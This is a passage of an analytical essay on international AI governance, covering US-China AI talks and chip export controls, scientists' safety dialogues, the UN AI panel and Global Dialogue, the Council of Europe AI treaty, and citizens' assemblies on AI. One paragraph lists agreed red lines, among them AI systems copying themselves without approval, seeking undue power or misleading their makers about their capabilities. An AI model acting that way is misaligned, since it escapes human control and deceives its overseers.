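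Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. He said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. American officers face the same pressure. Liao added that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers from both countries could work out such scenarios together without revealing real plans, which would teach them more than repeating that humans must be in control.

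More detail could emerge at two meetings. United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, though they are expected to discuss mainly tariffs and the trade truce.

### Chips and the wish to stay ahead

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced tighter rules to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. The rules target smuggling and the renting of computing power in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia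 whiplash*. The Chinese commerce ministry said the rules violated what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures, but a few days later it extended its pause on restricting exports of minerals that American chipmakers need.

Bessent told his interviewer that competition had nothing to do with the military agreement. This is partly right, because an army can keep humans in charge of its attacks whether or not it has the best chips. But the two governments would find it harder to agree to slow the development of AI itself. The earlier payoff example helps show what export controls do in that case.

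In that example, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, so it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is above two-thirds. Suppose the controls slow China enough that the United States would get 1 instead of 0 if it held back while China raced. It would then make sense for the United States to hold back at any chance above one-half. If the same controls mean that China would get −1 for holding back while the United States raced, China's threshold rises to three-quarters. China would also have less reason to expect American restraint, because it would have just seen the United States try to extend its lead.

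Supporters of export controls can fairly claim that a country with a large lead can take more care without falling behind. This assumes that the country wants to use its lead that way. Bessent, however, said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A larger lead might also make winning the race look more valuable and more likely, which would make Washington less willing to slow down.

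Trump spoke in Shenzhen against "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States would not allow anything to stifle AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He also called AI almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. An incident channel is compatible with this view because it does not require anyone to build less AI.

Beijing has not offered to slow down either. Before the September summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke more cautiously, and China's leaders want AI to stay under control, but their policy is to spread it quickly. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and devices with built-in AI to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027.

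Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the US National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest results of September might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would therefore require China to accept second place and the United States to give up the chance of a bigger lead. He still thought talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

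McGuire is probably right about the next year or two. But the limit he describes may not be permanent, because governments can change how much they value winning, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect, but it might also convince each government that the other had attacked it, which is a good reason to have the incident channel working before an accident happens.

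### What scientists have agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further in private meetings, as the Pugwash scientists did in the Cold War. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Participants have included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China.

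Participants in the talks agreed in Beijing in March 2024 on red lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. It should also not be able to mislead its makers about whether it could do these things. In Venice that September, the participants called for national authorities that would share incident reports and prepare joint emergency plans. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed how to keep advanced systems under human control.

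These statements are more specific than anything the two governments have signed. People who compete professionally agreed on them, which suggests that Chinese and American views of the dangers need not differ much. But the organisers invited people who were already worried, and none of the signers had to give up a chip, a product or a weapon.

A separate dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began in 2019 and focuses on national security. Its members include former officials such as Fu Ying, who was once China's vice foreign minister. They have worked on a common glossary of AI terms, which is close to what Liu Chong wants from the governments. They also discussed keeping AI out of nuclear decisions years before Biden and Xi did.

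Nothing in the public record shows that either government took its policy from these meetings. The Venice statement did call for sharing incident reports two years before Trump and Xi agreed to do so, and the Brookings group had discussed the subject of the Lima promise. But the Lima wording closely resembles what the American government had already promised in 2022, and the break-ins of 2026 would have given officials a reason to want a channel even if no scientist had proposed one. A Chinese standards committee listed the loss of human control among AI's risks in September 2024. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, so they may have influenced that list, or they may have been expressing a worry that officials already had.

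The private meetings have probably been most useful as preparation. When the governments wanted a promise about nuclear weapons, officials on both sides could consult people who had already discussed possible wording with each other. As with the test ban, politicians decided when to use that work.

### Managing a rivalry

The official talks are mostly crisis management, which means keeping an accident from turning into a conflict while the rivalry continues. The incident channel is the clearest example. Bessent described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The same officials also bargain over chips, minerals and tariffs.

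Deliberation is harder to find, though China's 2024 promise on nuclear weapons may be an example, since China adopted a principle that others had argued for. The promise may also have been an easy concession to a departing American president. Since then, neither government has publicly changed its view of how dangerous AI is or how fast to develop it because of something the other said. Some officials may be changing their minds in private, where they can admit doubts more easily, but no policy yet reflects this.

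Crisis management can still help make more ambitious cooperation possible. Each honest alert would give the recipient some evidence of how the sender behaves when honesty is embarrassing, which is the kind of evidence players in an assurance game need. The governments could begin before the next accident by exchanging full accounts of incidents that are already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and comparing which ones each would have reported.

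## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI, and the Council of Europe treaty

The United Nations now has two bodies on AI, a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue, but neither can make rules. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. China prefers the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

### Forty scientists

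The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. Anyone could apply, and three UN bodies reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then chose a list, which the Assembly voted on as a whole. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so even the United States and China have only two each.

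The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list in February 2026. Its delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank.

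The American objection exaggerates the panel's power. The panel may only summarise existing research, in a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". But governments could cite its findings against one another, as they did with scientific findings in the negotiations that Ulbert and colleagues studied. A government that wants to make decisions about AI without outside pressure therefore has some reason to dislike the panel.

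The panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), less than five months after the vote. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but may get it too late to act. One study it cites found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist, and developers largely design the safety tests for their own models.

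The panel also describes how few people make decisions about AI. About 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15 per cent in China, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. The panel warns that this concentration "could enable authoritarian capture", and that governments and businesses can use AI to monitor whole populations.

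The panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But the panel also wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between developers and governments. Most readers would call those recommendations, and the second favours the panel's own parent organisation.

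### Independence and influence

The UN's AI panel is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help to set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary line by line. Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the AI panel too, but that richer countries opposed any such influence.

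A related project, the *International AI Safety Report*, is older than the AI panel. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and Bengio chairs it too. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say over the text.

| | UN panel on AI | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report |
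|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Governments' part in the text | None, once they have appointed the members | Help set questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate advisers |
| Time between reports | One year | Six to seven years | About one year |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments weaken the wording. But a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. No government has approved anything the AI panel wrote, so governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike. AI changes so fast that a report on the AI of six years ago would be useless, so the panel was probably right to choose speed.

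The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued that a narrow report on advanced AI should stay separate from a broader UN one, because a single organisation running both might lose speed and focus. Governments now have roughly that arrangement. Tanner and colleagues write that specialists who met in July 2026 saw the two reports converging on the same risks. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because the two share a chair and the UN panel cites the narrower safety report for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma.

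The panel's independence from companies and donors is also in dispute. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and has not published its members' interests. They also complain that it smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to record. The panel says in its own report that its members had full discretion over the content and that none has to endorse every point.

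That answer doesn't show which points were contested, or by how many members. In February the British delegate had asked the panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and differences of opinion. Such rules would help most where findings conflict. For example, the panel cites a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. It attributes the difference to the two countries' institutions, but some members may have thought the studies measured different things.

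### Two days in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the Dialogue.

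eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two plenary sessions reserved for governments, one of two hours and one of an hour and a half. If all 163 delegations had shared that time equally, each would have had about 77 seconds, enough to read out some 170 words. Delegates could also speak in the thematic discussions, which ran two at a time. But even if governments had used every minute of every session, leaving none for scientists, companies and campaigners, each delegation would have had just over seven minutes.

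In 77 seconds, a delegate can state a position but cannot answer an objection to it. Delegates also had little reason to try, because there was no text to negotiate and the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves. This protected the meeting from the vetoes that have held up the talks on autonomous weapons, but it also meant that delegates didn't need to persuade each other. The preparations allowed more reasoning, with six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Overall, the process was closer to consultation than to deliberation.

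The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries must weigh it against the risks and build the capacity to use AI well, not just gain access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
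- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to the first three, which do not require them to stop doing anything. The United States had rejected much of the fourth five months earlier, so calling it convergence overstates the agreement. The list also leaves out a disagreement that emerged in the consultations. Governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A government with hardly any computing power may reasonably worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. Telling it about the risks will not change that unless somebody also offers it a share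 of the benefits.

Military AI was outside the Dialogue's remit. A June 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied the phrase "non-military domain" only to the wider agreement on digital technology behind the two bodies, but the final text applies it directly to the panel and the Dialogue. The panel therefore excludes military chemical and biological risks, though it can study a terrorist's use of AI to make a biological weapon. Guterres still called for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the meeting.

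Civilian policing is within the remit. Guterres complained that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent" (quoted in United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*). But Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, found both domestic surveillance and war largely missing from the discussions. Governments had agreed not to discuss war, but no rule kept them from discussing surveillance.

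### Complaints and answers

Five coalitions of campaigning groups welcomed the meeting in a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). But they said that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly, and that women and Indigenous peoples had too little say. They wanted the summary to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and systems that enable lethal force. The four areas of convergence include no such list.

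López defended the Dialogue by saying that an open and participatory process had given it credibility, according to IT-Online. Tammsaar hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. More than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, which gives the claim of openness some support. But openness does not address Aneja and Gupta's main objection, that people have documented many of these harms for years and the Dialogue has no way to turn another discussion into obligations. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, likewise asked for financing and measurable progress.

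Aneja and Gupta also criticised the absence of the United States, but Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke in favour of economic growth and rapid adoption of AI. More than 60 ministers attended, so sending an adviser suggests that the United States gave the meeting low priority.

The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and so far it has no mandate to meet after that. This time the co-chairs must also hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Arguing over the wording could make the process more deliberative but also easier to obstruct.

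### Summits and principles

Governments were already discussing AI at a separate series of summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. The host governments then widened the subject, and the summit's title changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025 and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

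The summits can move faster than the UN because the host chooses the guests and the agenda. They led to the safety report and to government institutes that test AI models, which is more than the Dialogue has achieved so far. But each host can drop the previous host's priorities. The UN panel calls the existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

UNESCO's 193 members had agreed on principles earlier still, when they all adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Under the recommendation, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China, which runs some of the most extensive surveillance in the world, was able to adopt it without changing how it watches its own citizens because the recommendation is not binding.

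### A treaty about government itself

The Council of Europe went further by producing the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024.

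The treaty requires each party to ensure that its public authorities respect human rights when they use AI. If a police force used software to decide whom to stop and search, for example, the government would have to assess the risks before and during use, keep records that let people challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and give them somewhere to complain. Each party must also take steps to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. It must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but the treaty itself does not ban any.

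In the treaty negotiations, the European Union wanted companies to have the same duties as public authorities, while the United States wanted each country to decide. Under the compromise, a company that acts for a public authority, for example by running a prison, must meet the same standard as that authority. For all other companies, a government may either apply the treaty's duties or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. A government could probably argue that voluntary promises by companies count as appropriate measures.

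The exemptions matter more for concentrated power. The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Security services can fairly argue that they cannot tell a suspected spy which software identified him, and several governments would probably not have signed without this exemption. But each government decides, at least at first, what counts as national security, and rulers who act against their opponents usually call them a threat to it.

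The treaty creates no court, so the parties report to a conference of their own representatives and set up their own supervisors at home. It enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. A year after the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius, more than a dozen states and the European Union had signed it, but fewer than five had ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify it under President Trump, who rejects global regulation of AI.

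An older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, has already done more about automated policing. In 2019 the Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had ridden the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. The judges needed only the Convention and the power to hear his case, not a special law on AI. But the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine, and the Russian government no longer carried out the court's judgments.

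### Why governments resist

Governments accept outside limits on their weapons partly because their rivals accept limits in return. They get no such exchange from rules about how they treat their own citizens. A government that watches its own citizens does little direct harm to neighbouring countries, so those countries have little reason to spend money or risk goodwill to stop it. They also cannot threaten to respond in kind, since no government would punish a foreign police state by spying on its own population.

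There is also a principled objection that voters can't remove a panel of foreign experts or judges the way they can remove a government that polices them badly. This is a good argument in a country with fair elections and independent courts. It is much weaker where the government uses AI to identify and silence people who would vote against it, because an outside rule would then protect voters' ability to decide. In February, the American delegate combined a version of this argument with a commercial one about economic competition.

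Countries can also want international rules to protect their sovereignty. In June 2026 an American export order made Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. Foreign governments that depended on those models had no say in the decision. The UN panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may lose practical control over the standards those systems follow. A small state may therefore give up little real independence by accepting common rules, and gain some protection from larger states.

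States have sometimes chosen to bind themselves. In "The Origins of Human Rights Regimes" (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found that when governments designed the European human rights system around 1950, newer and less secure democracies such as Italy and West Germany wanted it to have binding powers, while Britain and other long-established democracies resisted. He argued that leaders of the newer democracies feared what a later government at home might do, and wanted a foreign court to make a return to dictatorship harder.

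The same motive could lead parties to support limits on automated police and soldiers. A party that expects to lose an election eventually has good reason to stop its successors from commanding a force that never refuses an order. The Council of Europe's treaty gives such a party only limited help, because a ruler could place that force under national defence or security, and nothing in the treaty requires a machine to refuse an unlawful order. A stronger rule would have to cover armed forces whenever a government uses them against its own population. Governments would be more likely to accept this rule before they own such machines, while each party still has to consider that its opponents might control them.

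## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls across borders

Organisers have now tried both citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls internationally. Both methods depend on participants being free to change their minds. People chosen by lot have that freedom, whereas diplomats who lose an argument at the United Nations usually have to ask their government before changing position. But people chosen by lot cannot commit a government to anything.

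### From the lottery to the vote

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear and question specialists with different views. They discuss the issue in small groups, where a facilitator keeps the most confident members from doing all the talking, and at the end they draft recommendations and vote on them.

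A deliberative poll uses the same lottery, briefing and small groups as a citizens' assembly, but participants don't draft recommendations. They answer the same questionnaire before and after, and the organisers publish the difference. A control group that answers both questionnaires without attending shows how much opinion would have changed without the event.

A Swiss assembly on AI followed the first model on a small scale. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to give up four days, and 40 of those met over two weekends in November 2025. The volunteers, only about one in forty of those who got a letter, were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. A weighted draw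 corrected part of the difference, but it could not correct for traits nobody had asked about, such as patience with long meetings.

The 40 participants were free to choose their issues. They chose five and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, and a label for work made by humans. None of the proposals concerned weapons. The EPFL centre had started the project itself, so no public body had promised to respond.

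### One member for 80 million people

In an assembly of 100 for a world of eight billion, each member represents 80 million people. However, the accuracy of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. Suppose half of humanity would support a proposal after hearing the evidence. Support in a random group of 100 would usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. The range would be the same for 100 Belgians if half of Belgium supported it. If 85 of the 100 agree, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. A narrow majority could easily be due to chance, unlike one this large. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

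Drawing 100 people at random from the world's population represents individual countries poorly. A country of 80 million people, about the size of Germany, can expect one member, but the chance that it gets none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. New Zealand would get a member in about one draw in sixteen, while India and China together would have about 35. Such an assembly can show roughly how common an informed opinion is in the world, but not how common it is in Germany.

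These figures also assume that organisers draw people at random, which is very hard to do worldwide because nobody has a list of everyone.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

The first global citizens' assembly recruited its members through a lottery of places. An algorithm picked 100 points on the globe, favouring populated areas, and a local organisation near each point looked for candidates. The 100 members came from 49 countries. They met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks, starting in October 2021, to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively.

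*The Global Climate Assembly*, by De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, draws on an evaluation by sixteen researchers who watched sessions, read transcripts and interviewed participants. About 77 per cent of the assembly's members came from the Global South, close to its share of the world's population. The organisers also wanted the proportion of climate sceptics to match the world's. The local hosts struggled to find people who would deny that climate change was a global crisis, so nobody argued the sceptics' case.

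Discussions often resembled school lessons. Members rarely challenged the experts, and one facilitator complained that people paraphrased the briefing text whenever they were asked what they thought. Discussion was in English with interpreters, so native speakers could reply at once while others waited for a translation, and many members felt intimidated. Some women could not safely walk to a place with internet access for late-night sessions. Most of the central organising team was European, and the agenda favoured cutting emissions over adapting to a hotter climate, although adaptation matters more to many poor countries.

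The assembly presented its declaration on the opening day of COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Governments had prepared their positions long before. According to the Global Assembly's own summary, members ratified the final text on 18 December, about five weeks after the conference ended.

*Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the recommendations, although Guterres praised the assembly. About 70 per cent of members had expected the assembly to make a considerable difference, and just over half still did afterwards.

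The members produced general statements that negotiators could easily ignore, partly because the organisers wanted the assembly to be independent. The organisers avoided seeking a formal mandate, which might have let governments set the questions. They also considered steering members towards coal, which they expected to be a major dispute in Glasgow, but decided against it. These choices protected the members' freedom, but the organisers could have protected it and still focused the assembly on a specific decision. They could have asked a government or UN body to name a decision it had to make, then kept that body out of the deliberation so that members could choose their own answer.

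### Food and climate in 2026

A second global assembly met from 17 January to 14 March 2026 and asked what should change in how people grow, share and eat food. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes fourteen online sessions of three hours each, with working groups arranged by time zone. The 105 members came from 60 countries and territories, according to Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. The organisers again drew places by lot, but this time gave slightly more weight to regions threatened by climate change.

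Members adopted 22 calls to action, each with at least 85 per cent support. One was for governments to direct at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the talks, including among people from livestock communities, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026).

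Its writer, Rich Wilson, works for the Iswe Foundation, which helped organise the assembly. He thinks the shift proves that people reach such conclusions by themselves when they have time and evidence. The shift does suggest that members were listening, but they learned most of what they knew about the subject from speakers the organisers had chosen, and different speakers might have changed their views less. Organisers could test this by running two assemblies on the same question with separately chosen speakers.

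This assembly had better political connections than the first. In November 2025 Brazil, which was presiding over that year's climate conference, launched a "Citizens' Track" to link local assemblies with a permanent global one. Iswe Foundation's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) called this a direct, formal role in shaping policy, but Brazil's official promised only a formal presentation of the findings at the Bonn climate meeting in mid-2026, which nobody had to act on. The next full conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without a main outcome document, as Bianet's *COP31* reported, so the 22 calls had no such text to influence.

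### Polls on AI, paid for by AI companies

The largest international trials on AI are deliberative polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run with technology companies, mostly Meta. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, and another 1,108 served as a control group. People in different countries answered the same questions but did not deliberate with one another, and Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) call the discussions "four independent deliberations" in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

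A year later, 887 people in five other countries discussed AI agents, according to *Community Forums*. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum of 503 people in the United States and India, sponsored by Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft. Meta's separate report on AI glasses covers 319 Americans.

That report, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), compares how many participants at each forum thought AI had a positive effect on their lives.

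| Year | Country | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 |

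Every group became more favourable towards AI after deliberating. Sponsorship by technology companies may have influenced some groups, but the Swiss members also became more favourable without such a sponsor, although a university AI centre hosted them. People may fear a technology less once they understand it. Before deliberating, the American participants in 2025 were 11.6 points less favourable than those in 2023, a larger difference than deliberation produced in either year.

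Liking AI more did not make the participants want fewer rules. Support for having no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 35.8 to 24.3 per cent, so some people apparently changed sides. Opposition to glasses that record whenever they choose rose by 18 points, but support fell by only 2.2. In net terms, nearly all the new opponents had been undecided or had no opinion, so in this case deliberation probably formed opinions more than it changed them.

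It is harder to find out what the companies did with the answers. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that people wanted to approve an agent's important actions themselves and to know when they were dealing with an AI, but it mentions no product or policy that changed as a result. Meta may have used the findings internally, but outsiders cannot tell. The company could make this clear by announcing before each forum which decision the results will inform and explaining afterwards what it decided.

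In 2023 Anthropic went further and trained an experimental model on principles collected from about 1,000 Americans. The model's answers were less biased in some areas, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. But a small internal team, with advice from outside experts, wrote the new principles that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026.

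### Proposals for genome editing and AI

In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed in *Science* a global citizens' assembly on genome editing. It would bring together at least 100 people from around the world, none of whom worked or campaigned in the field. The proposal suited genome editing because scientific academies had asked for broad societal consensus without saying who could report it. Dryzek had argued since 2011 that governments would find a world assembly chosen by lot less threatening than an elected one, because the United States would not see it as a rival to Congress and China would not have to hold elections.

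The proposed assembly has apparently never met. A British citizens' jury did discuss editing embryos in 2022, and most of its members voted to ask the government to consider changing the law. All the jurors had experience of inherited conditions, in themselves or their families. They knew better than most people what such a disease means, but their vote cannot show what the country thinks. Disabled people who regard their condition as part of who they are might want yet another mix of jurors. The choice of who counts as affected can therefore influence the verdict.

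Landemore's 2026 proposal for AI has three stages. First, companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Participants in online meetings would then debate the draft. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly, ideally under the United Nations, that could approve or replace the text.

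She starts with the chatbots because she fears there is no time for the slower stages, and she accepts that their users are not a fair sample. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are not officially available in mainland China, so the first draft would leave out most people in one of the two countries whose restraint matters most. She also expects governments that refuse to take part to lose access to joint research and perhaps to chips, but no government has offered to impose those penalties. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades without a court to enforce it, but governments had voted for that declaration themselves.

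A more modest proposal is a citizens' track on AI at the United Nations, modelled on the one for climate. Tim Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, wants leaders to create "docking points" where official meetings would consider the results of public deliberations. The obvious place for these is the Global Dialogue on AI. The Swiss foreign ministry has already helped host a planning workshop.

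Davies and his co-writers say that participation can break deadlock between governments, but climate assemblies have not yet shown this internationally. The organisers of the 2021 assembly also described linking it to governments as "docking", and governments ignored the result. A useful link would require officials to reply in writing to each recommendation by a fixed date, including the ones they reject.

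### Nobody to receive the answer

A national citizens' assembly usually reports to a government or parliament that can act on its recommendations. The Irish parliament set up an assembly that recommended legalising abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and voters agreed in 2018. In France, President Macron asked a citizens' convention for climate measures, and several of its 149 proposals became law. But the Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote that in global governance "there is no one in charge". The United Nations can receive a global assembly's report, but it cannot make Russia or the United States follow the recommendations.

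Citizens also cannot remove the reasons governments race. But they could add the views of the civilians at risk, which are missing from the talks on autonomous weapons. Nobody has properly asked these civilians whether they would accept more deaths so that no machine decides to kill. An assembly of people from places recently at war could at least make it harder for either side in the dispute over these weapons to claim civilians' support.

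Some people invited to such an assembly could not speak freely at home. Meta's 2024 forum, which discussed how AI agents should treat their users, included Saudi Arabia and Turkey. A question about police surveillance would be riskier to answer, since Saudi courts have jailed people for posts on social media. People might decline the invitation or praise their government out of fear, and the organisers could not easily tell sincere support from caution. Anonymous written discussion would help if the police could not read it, but members would find it harder to judge one another's sincerity.

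Sponsors also have a less visible form of control because they choose the questions. Meta's forum on glasses asked participants to consider sharing data "in exchange for AI development leading to better products and services". The exchange may be real, but the wording assumes the benefit. The forum also asked how people should use the glasses, without an option to say that companies should not sell them. Independent advisers checked the briefing material for balance, but a balanced treatment of the chosen questions can still omit a better one.

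Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz, who both work on public participation, argued before the 2025 Paris AI summit that useful deliberation on AI happens more easily in cities and regions. People there know how a system will affect them, and a council can act on what they decide. The argument is strong for decisions that a council controls, such as whether local police may use facial recognition. The 1976 review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked partly because the city could set laboratory rules.

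The case for local deliberation is less convincing for dangers that cross borders, since a city cannot limit a foreign army or a laboratory abroad. Organisers could still put the same question to assemblies in many places, each with its own local speakers. Similar conclusions in Lagos, Lyon and Lahore would be better evidence of common ground than one video call with a member from each city, and different conclusions would show negotiators where the disagreement was. A joint meeting of delegates from each assembly would be worth holding afterwards, because only there could people from different countries answer one another.

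### Machines that draft the common ground

Facilitators and interpreters make large deliberations expensive, so organisers are trying to replace some of this labour with AI. On Stanford's platform, software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members to talk and intervenes when somebody is abusive. These tasks have more effect on who speaks than on what the group concludes.

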